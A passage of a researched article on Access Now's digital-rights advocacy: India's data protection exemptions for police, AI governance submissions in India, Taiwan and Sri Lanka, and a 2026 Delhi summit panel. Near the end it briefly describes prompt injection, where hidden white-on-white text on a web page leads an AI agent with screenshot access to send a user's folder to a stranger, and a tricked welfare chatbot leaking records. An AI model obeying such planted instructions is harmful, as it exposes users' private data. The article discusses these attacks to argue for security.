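A government committee published the first draft in July 2018. That October, Access Now found that it met only four of 15 criteria. The score is a rough measure because it weights every criterion equally. It also obscures one of the draft's strengths, which is that its limits on state security exemptions were stricter than those in any later version.

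| Version | Exemption for state security |
|---|---|
| 2018 draft | A law must authorise the data processing, which must be necessary and proportionate |
| 2019 bill | The government may exempt any agency by a written order that gives reasons, subject to safeguards it sets itself |
| 2021 committee version | The government keeps that power, but its procedure must be fair and proportionate |
| 2022 draft | The government may exempt any state body by notification |
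| 2023 Act | The government may exempt any state body by notification |

Access Now criticised the bill again in 2021, when a parliamentary committee left the government's power to exempt its own agencies largely intact. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, and a press release listed on Chima's Access Now profile page accused it of "slamming the brakes indefinitely on privacy safeguards". The government published a new draft that November, but it dropped the requirements for written reasons and a fair procedure. Access Now objected in a submission on the draft, but Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023 with the exemption power still in it.

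Two exemptions matter most for police facial recognition. Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt a state body from the whole Act by notification, on grounds such as national security and public order. Section 17(1), which applies without a notification, lifts most duties from anyone who processes personal data to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, leaving little more than an obligation to keep the data secure.

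If the police photographed Masood again with the whole Act in force, they could say they were preventing crime. The Act would then not require them to tell him why they took the picture, show him what they held or erase it. He could complain if they failed to secure the data, but only to a Data Protection Board whose members the central government appoints.

Access Now made its submission on the draft rules in March 2025, after its best chance to change the exemptions had passed. Rules can add procedures and safeguards, but they cannot repeal a section of the Act. The government issued the final rules in November 2025 and left the exemptions in place. The rules also allow the government to demand personal data from companies for security reasons and to forbid the companies from telling the person concerned.

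The timetable also favours the state. Under the November 2025 notification, most of the duties on organisations and the rights of individuals begin only in May 2027, after 18 months, but an amendment that makes it easier for officials to refuse freedom of information requests for personal information took effect at once. Journalists and transparency campaigners have challenged the Act in the Supreme Court, with this amendment as a main target. In February 2026 the Court agreed to consider their petitions but declined to suspend the provisions. The amendment could make it harder to find out which officials approved a facial recognition system, though it wouldn't necessarily have blocked the request that revealed Delhi's 80% threshold, because the threshold is not personal information.

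### The government's defence

Ministers defend the exemptions as narrow and necessary. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the Act, told Parliament in August 2023 that Europe's data protection regulation had 16 exemptions and the Indian bill only four. Officials have also cited emergencies such as natural disasters, when asking for consent would be absurd. The case for exempting criminal investigations is even clearer, because a suspect who could demand to see the police file, or have it erased, could wreck the inquiry.

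This justifies some exemptions, but not ones as broad as these. The police could delay telling a suspect about a search and still have to delete an innocent person's photograph. Vaishnaw's count of exemptions is also a poor comparison, because one broad exemption can remove more protection than a dozen narrow ones. European governments must write any limits on data rights into law and show that those limits are necessary and proportionate. A separate European directive governs police data, and independent authorities supervise compliance. Access Now could accept that the police need special rules and still object that the Indian Act contains hardly any such rules.

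Even a stronger data protection law would not settle who authorises secret surveillance. In July 2021, news organisations reported that a leaked list of possible targets of Pegasus, spyware sold to governments by the Israeli company NSO Group, included the phone numbers of Indian journalists, activists and politicians. Chima responded by demanding independent oversight of surveillance. In India, senior officials approve the interception of communications and a committee of other officials reviews their orders, with no judge involved. A committee appointed by the Supreme Court later found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined. It could not establish that the malware was Pegasus, and it reported that the government had not cooperated.

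### Australia's privacy reform

In September 2024 Access Now responded to a privacy reform bill in Australia, where the existing law had gaps. Australia has had a Privacy Act since 1988, enforced by an independent commissioner. The bill created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and required organisations to disclose more about automated decisions. The government postponed other changes, including an end to the exemption for most small businesses.

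Australia also exempts its intelligence agencies from the Privacy Act, and the new right to sue does not extend to them. The Act does cover the federal police, with exceptions for law enforcement. In 2021 the commissioner found that the police had broken the Act by trying out Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on billions of photographs from the internet, without first doing a privacy impact assessment.

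## Government use of AI: submissions in Asia and the 2026 Delhi summit

Data protection law applies to a government's AI system only if it handles personal data, and in India the state can often exempt itself. Chima and his colleagues have also commented on AI policy, asking governments to disclose the systems they use and, in Taiwan and Sri Lanka, to rule out some uses.

### The March 2025 submission to MeitY

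In January 2025, MeitY published a draft report on how India should govern AI. Access Now replied in March with a short set of comments, which Chima signed with Maheshwari and Shruti Narayan, the organisation's regional policy counsel. The three "strongly support" the draft's principles and mostly ask for additions.

The draft recommended voluntary commitments to publish transparency reports and disclose what AI systems are for. Access Now's most important request is to make these "mandatory and not optional for government actors". The wording leaves some doubt about whether companies should be bound too, but the submission later accepts voluntary commitments from industry, so it probably means only the government. Treating the two differently makes sense because people can leave a company that tells them too little but can't choose another police force or ration office.

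Access Now also asks for information about the type of data used to train a system, because even a very large dataset can leave out many kinds of people. It wants environmental impact assessments, a role for civil society in advising the planned committee of ministries, and channels for users and researchers to report errors. MeitY had proposed a database of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. Access Now asks that the public be able to engage with the database and scrutinise it.

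The submission doesn't mention facial recognition. Two months earlier, the same three people had signed comments in which Access Now (2025) urged Sri Lanka to ban indiscriminate biometric surveillance. The Indian comments are brief and follow MeitY's draft closely, which probably explains the omission better than a change of position does. Mandatory disclosure would also reveal police systems, but an official who read only this submission would not learn that Access Now wants some of those systems banned.

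### Why tracing conflicts with encryption

MeitY's draft gave traceability as an example of a technical measure against deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people). Access Now asks the ministry not to consider traceability for end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

On such a service, the sender's phone scrambles each message so that only the recipient's phone can unscramble it. The company's server passes the message on but can't read it. If the recipient forwards the message, their phone scrambles it again, and the server can't detect that the two messages have the same content.

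To trace a deepfake to the first person who sent it, the company would need to link the copies. It could attach a permanent identifier that stays with a message when it is forwarded, or store a digital fingerprint of every message alongside the sender's identity. With fingerprints, the police could compute the one for a video and ask for the earliest match. Nobody knows in advance which message the police will ask about, so the company would have to keep these records on everyone. The messages would stay encrypted, but an official with a copy of a leaked document could use the records to find out who had shared it.

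Access Now is right that this would force encrypted services to "fundamentally alter their architecture". Tracing also might not work well against deepfakes, because cropping a video changes an ordinary digital fingerprint, and the first person to share it on one service may have copied it from another.

Access Now instead suggests better reporting tools and ways for users to check where a file came from. Reporting doesn't weaken the encryption, because the recipient already has a readable copy and can send it to the company. It won't always identify an anonymous creator, though, so investigators would lose some leads. India's IT Rules of 2021 already required large messaging services to identify a message's first originator when ordered to, and WhatsApp challenged the requirement in court that year.

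### What the final guidelines adopted

MeitY set up a drafting committee in July 2025, and the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) followed in November. The committee concluded that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" given its current assessment of the risks. It preferred to enforce existing laws, amend them where they fall short and encourage voluntary measures, some of which might later become compulsory.

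| Access Now's request | Final guidelines |
|---|---|
| Government bodies must disclose their use of AI | Companies publish transparency reports; the recommendations on accountability set no matching duty for government bodies |
| Information about training data | Regulators should understand how data moves through development; users should get explanations where feasible |
| Channels for reporting errors | Organisations should have to offer accessible complaint channels, in several languages |
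| An incident database open to public scrutiny | A national database that accepts reports from individuals and organisations, with confidentiality for organisations that report themselves |
| Civil society consulted on policy | An expert committee on content standards, with members from government, industry, academia and standards bodies |
| No tracing on encrypted services | No stated exemption; further study of tracing tools, including their risks to privacy |
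| Environmental impact assessments | General encouragement of smaller, more efficient models |

The closest match is on complaints. The committee wants people to be able to report harm without fear of retaliation, and organisations to use the complaints to improve their products. BOOM's *MeitY Unveils India's AI Governance Guidelines* reports that, according to the head of the government's AI programme, more than 650 submissions shaped the text, so Access Now can't be given sole credit for this.

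The passage on tracing is also milder than Access Now might have feared. Most of its examples involve linking content to the AI model that made it rather than to the person who sent it. But the committee left the matter to later reviews, so the threat to encrypted services remains.

The decision against a separate law is harder to judge. In Access Now's *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), a response to Taiwan's proposed AI law, Chima and a colleague rejected the idea that AI is unregulated. They pointed out that data protection and other laws already apply to it, though these may need updating. The Indian committee reasoned similarly.

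This approach works better for companies than for the state. The committee cites the Data Protection Act as a check on the misuse of personal data, but the Act's exemptions cover much of what the police do. The committee also leaves enforcement to sector regulators. Its examples are the regulators for banking, securities, telecoms and competition, none of which supervises the police or ration offices. In December 2025, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Guidelines cannot guarantee that, because a department can ignore them without breaking the law.

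The committee's principle of "Innovation over Restraint" favours responsible innovation when all else is equal. The government's Press Information Bureau (2026) dropped that qualification in an explainer, writing that the guidelines put innovation over restraint.

The foreword praises Aadhaar as part of a "globally replicable model". The committee recommends combining AI with India's public identity and payment systems, and argues that poorer countries could then offer AI services cheaply to many people. That may be true, but Access Now's #WhyID campaign has spent years asking governments not to follow similar advice.

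### Taiwan's AI Basic Act

Access Now asked for much more in Taiwan. Chima and J.S. Vakau, the group's senior policy analyst for East Asia, signed its September 2024 submission, which they acknowledge adapts earlier work by colleagues. They asked for a public register of AI systems, covering at least those used by public authorities, and for studies of each system's effect on fundamental rights before and during its use. They also said agencies should not deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

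Access Now also says that some systems should never be deployed, including remote biometric identification and automated gender "detection". It calls a risk-based approach "erroneous" because such an approach encourages governments to think that safeguards can fix any system, yet it asks Taiwan to define risk as risk to human rights and require agencies to reduce it. The two positions are compatible if a few uses are banned outright and all others have to pass a test, but Access Now does not explicitly say this in the submission.

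Taiwan's legislature passed the law on 23 December 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. The law has only 20 clauses, and Li and Hsiung point out in *AI Watch* that it places no obligations on the private sector. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, an official summary, lists seven principles for the government, including privacy and accountability, but no public register or prohibited uses. The ministry must still write the framework for classifying risks, so it could adopt Access Now's definition of risk.

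The Taiwan Association for Human Rights criticized the draft much more harshly. It complained of gaps in accountability and remedies, and of principles without guidance on how to apply them. Access Now had asked for clarification on some of these points but called the draft "progressive". A way to complain would help someone wronged by a government system more than an eighth principle would, so the local group's assessment seems more accurate.

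### Sri Lanka's AI strategy

The January 2025 submission on Sri Lanka's draft strategy is the most detailed of the three. Access Now objects to the draft's goal of "rapid acceleration" and to the fear, expressed in the draft, of being left behind in a global race. The submission's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm treated dual nationality and foreign-sounding names as signs of possible fraud. The authorities wrongly accused thousands of families and ordered them to repay benefits, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

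The submission asks Parliament to require a public register of every AI or automated decision-making system that a public body is developing, testing or using. Each entry would give the system's purpose, whom it affects, who built it, what data it uses and how much control a human has over the final decision. It would also name a contact for people who want to challenge an error. A Dutch parent could have learned from such an entry that nationality counted against them, if the description was specific enough.

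Access Now also wants to ban using AI as the sole basis for deciding who can get essential services. Sri Lanka's data protection law lets people ask for a review of some automated decisions, but only if no human was involved and the effect is "irreversible and continuous". An agency could escape the rule by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. Access Now therefore wants a right to an explanation even when a human helped make the decision.

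One recommendation goes too far as worded. It would prohibit automated processes in any decision with a legal or significant effect, which could stop a computer from calculating a pension by a fixed formula. The explanation beneath it makes only the more reasonable claim that automation can't completely replace human judgment in such cases.

It is unclear whether Sri Lanka adopted the strategy. The Ministry of Digital Economy took comments on a draft until 14 March 2025. That June, the government moved its AI policy work into new institutions, as ICTA's *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025) announced. A year later, the cabinet approved the drafting of a Digital Economy Bill that will also deal with AI, according to The Morning's *Cabinet approves drafting of Digital Economy Bill* (2026). Access Now could use the bill to argue again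 for a register with legal force.

In LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026), the researcher Merl Chandana says that Sri Lankan organisations already use AI in health, transport and finance.

### Labels for AI-generated content

India has been more willing to write binding rules for AI-generated content than for the government's own use of AI. The draft IT Rules of 2026, for example, would require a continuous visible label on such content. In its May response, Access Now calls a watermark "at best a weak signal" and warns that people may treat it as proof. A photograph with one small AI edit could carry the same label as an entirely invented scene. Access Now also insists that labels should not identify the creator, out of the same concern for privacy that leads it to object to tracing.

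Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) urged the government to withdraw the draft, mainly because it would treat ordinary users who comment on the news like registered publishers. Access Now shares that worry. It also objects to MeitY's plan to keep consultation responses confidential, and asks for an open process in which people can read and build on each other's comments.

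### Chima at the Delhi summit

On 20 February 2026, Chima spoke at the India AI Impact Summit on a panel that Access Now organised with Global Partners Digital, another digital rights group. Digital Watch's *AI Meets Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026) includes a transcript, which is better evidence of his own views than the submissions he signed with others. The accompanying summary is less reliable because it attributes to him the point that privacy and security support each other, which Lea Kaspar, the head of Global Partners Digital, made in her closing remarks.

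The moderator asked whether governments would act only after an AI "Chernobyl moment". Chima answered that too much of the discussion of AI security had come from "very particular existential risk concerns which are still valid". Existential risks threaten human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He recalled that talk of AI and security at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain had centred on nuclear facilities, and said, "that's actually not the concern we face every day". He was more worried about weaknesses in ordinary devices and services.

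Chima's account of Bletchley is too narrow, because the declaration governments signed there expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By 2026, enthusiasm for rapid adoption probably competed for attention more than existential risk did. Chima also criticised that enthusiasm, asking, "maybe should we go slower?" He quoted a sticker on his laptop from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which changes Silicon Valley's old motto to "move deliberately and maintain things".

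He also predicted that security fixes would reach businesses and powerful people first, and people who depend on government systems and public welfare last. He gave no figures, but experience with Aadhaar offers some support for the prediction. In 2026, labourers with worn fingerprints were still waiting for alternatives to fingerprint scans at some ration shops.

### Two kinds of incident report

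Chima said that AI and cybersecurity specialists had built incident reporting systems "that don't interconnect with each other", despite good intentions on both sides.

Suppose someone tricks a welfare office's chatbot into revealing applicants' records. A cybersecurity report would describe the breach and how to close it, while an AI incident report would describe how the model behaved and whom it harmed. If neither report refers to the other, another office using the same chatbot may find one and miss the other. A wrong face match that leads to an arrest might not appear in cybersecurity reports, because nobody broke into a system.

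India's guidelines had partly addressed this problem three months earlier. The committee proposed a national AI incident database that could draw on smaller ones, all using a standard format. It also wanted to monitor weaknesses in AI through the existing reporting systems of CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team. CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, has separately proposed a reporting framework for India and examined the limits of existing IT incident systems. On the panel, Nikolas Schmidt of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, said his organisation had developed a framework for reporting AI incidents and that the discussion could include cybersecurity incidents.

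The Indian committee wants organisations to report failures without fear of penalties. Confidentiality should encourage them to do so, but it could also prevent the public from learning which department's system failed. Even in confidence, a police force has little reason to report a wrongful arrest it made, so the database will need reports from the people harmed and their lawyers.

### Lessons from cyber diplomacy

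Chima wants AI diplomats to build on the norms for state conduct in cyberspace that governments have spent 10 to 15 years negotiating. These norms are voluntary, but he argued that they still have some value because states, in agreeing to them, also recognised that international law applies to their cyber operations. He feared that newcomers would accidentally undo such gains.

His example was a company's campaign for a "digital Geneva Convention". He said the idea horrified government lawyers because "the Geneva Conventions already apply to digital as well". Calling for a new convention implies that no law governs what states are doing now. The warning is useful, though a new treaty can also confirm existing law and add to it.

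Cyber diplomacy is an imperfect model for AI diplomacy. Anne Marie Engtoft, Denmark's technology ambassador, told the same panel that cyberattacks were still increasing every year and that efforts to stop them were "terribly behind". Cyber norms also deal mainly with how states treat each other, and similar norms for AI would do little for an Indian whose own government misidentifies them. AI diplomacy therefore can't replace the domestic rules Access Now wants.

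### Incentives or regulation

Udbhav Tiwari, a vice president at the encrypted messaging service Signal, was more sceptical about what governments can achieve. He said that "you can't regulate your way into making organizations practice good cybersecurity", and that good security is "as often about incentives as it is about regulation".

His main example was Microsoft Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so that users can search what they have seen. The screenshots can include Signal messages, which are readable once they appear on the screen. If an AI agent has access to the screenshots, an attacker could obtain the messages without breaking Signal's encryption by using prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the AI reads. For example, a web page might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to send a folder to a stranger,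 and the agent may follow the instruction.

Tiwari said that Microsoft, under pressure from critics, delayed Recall by a year and improved its security. He expects banks and hospitals, as paying customers, to demand more such changes. Schmidt replied, "I'm not sure I agree with that", but accepted that companies have an interest in showing they are trustworthy. He pointed to an international reporting framework under which leading AI developers publish how they manage risks.

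Tiwari's argument works best where the customer suffers from the product's faults. When the police buy facial recognition, the people it wrongly matches suffer instead, and they can't switch to another supplier. If Chima is right that welfare recipients will get security fixes last, the market is unlikely to help them much sooner. Legal duties on the government would protect both groups better, provided someone enforces them.
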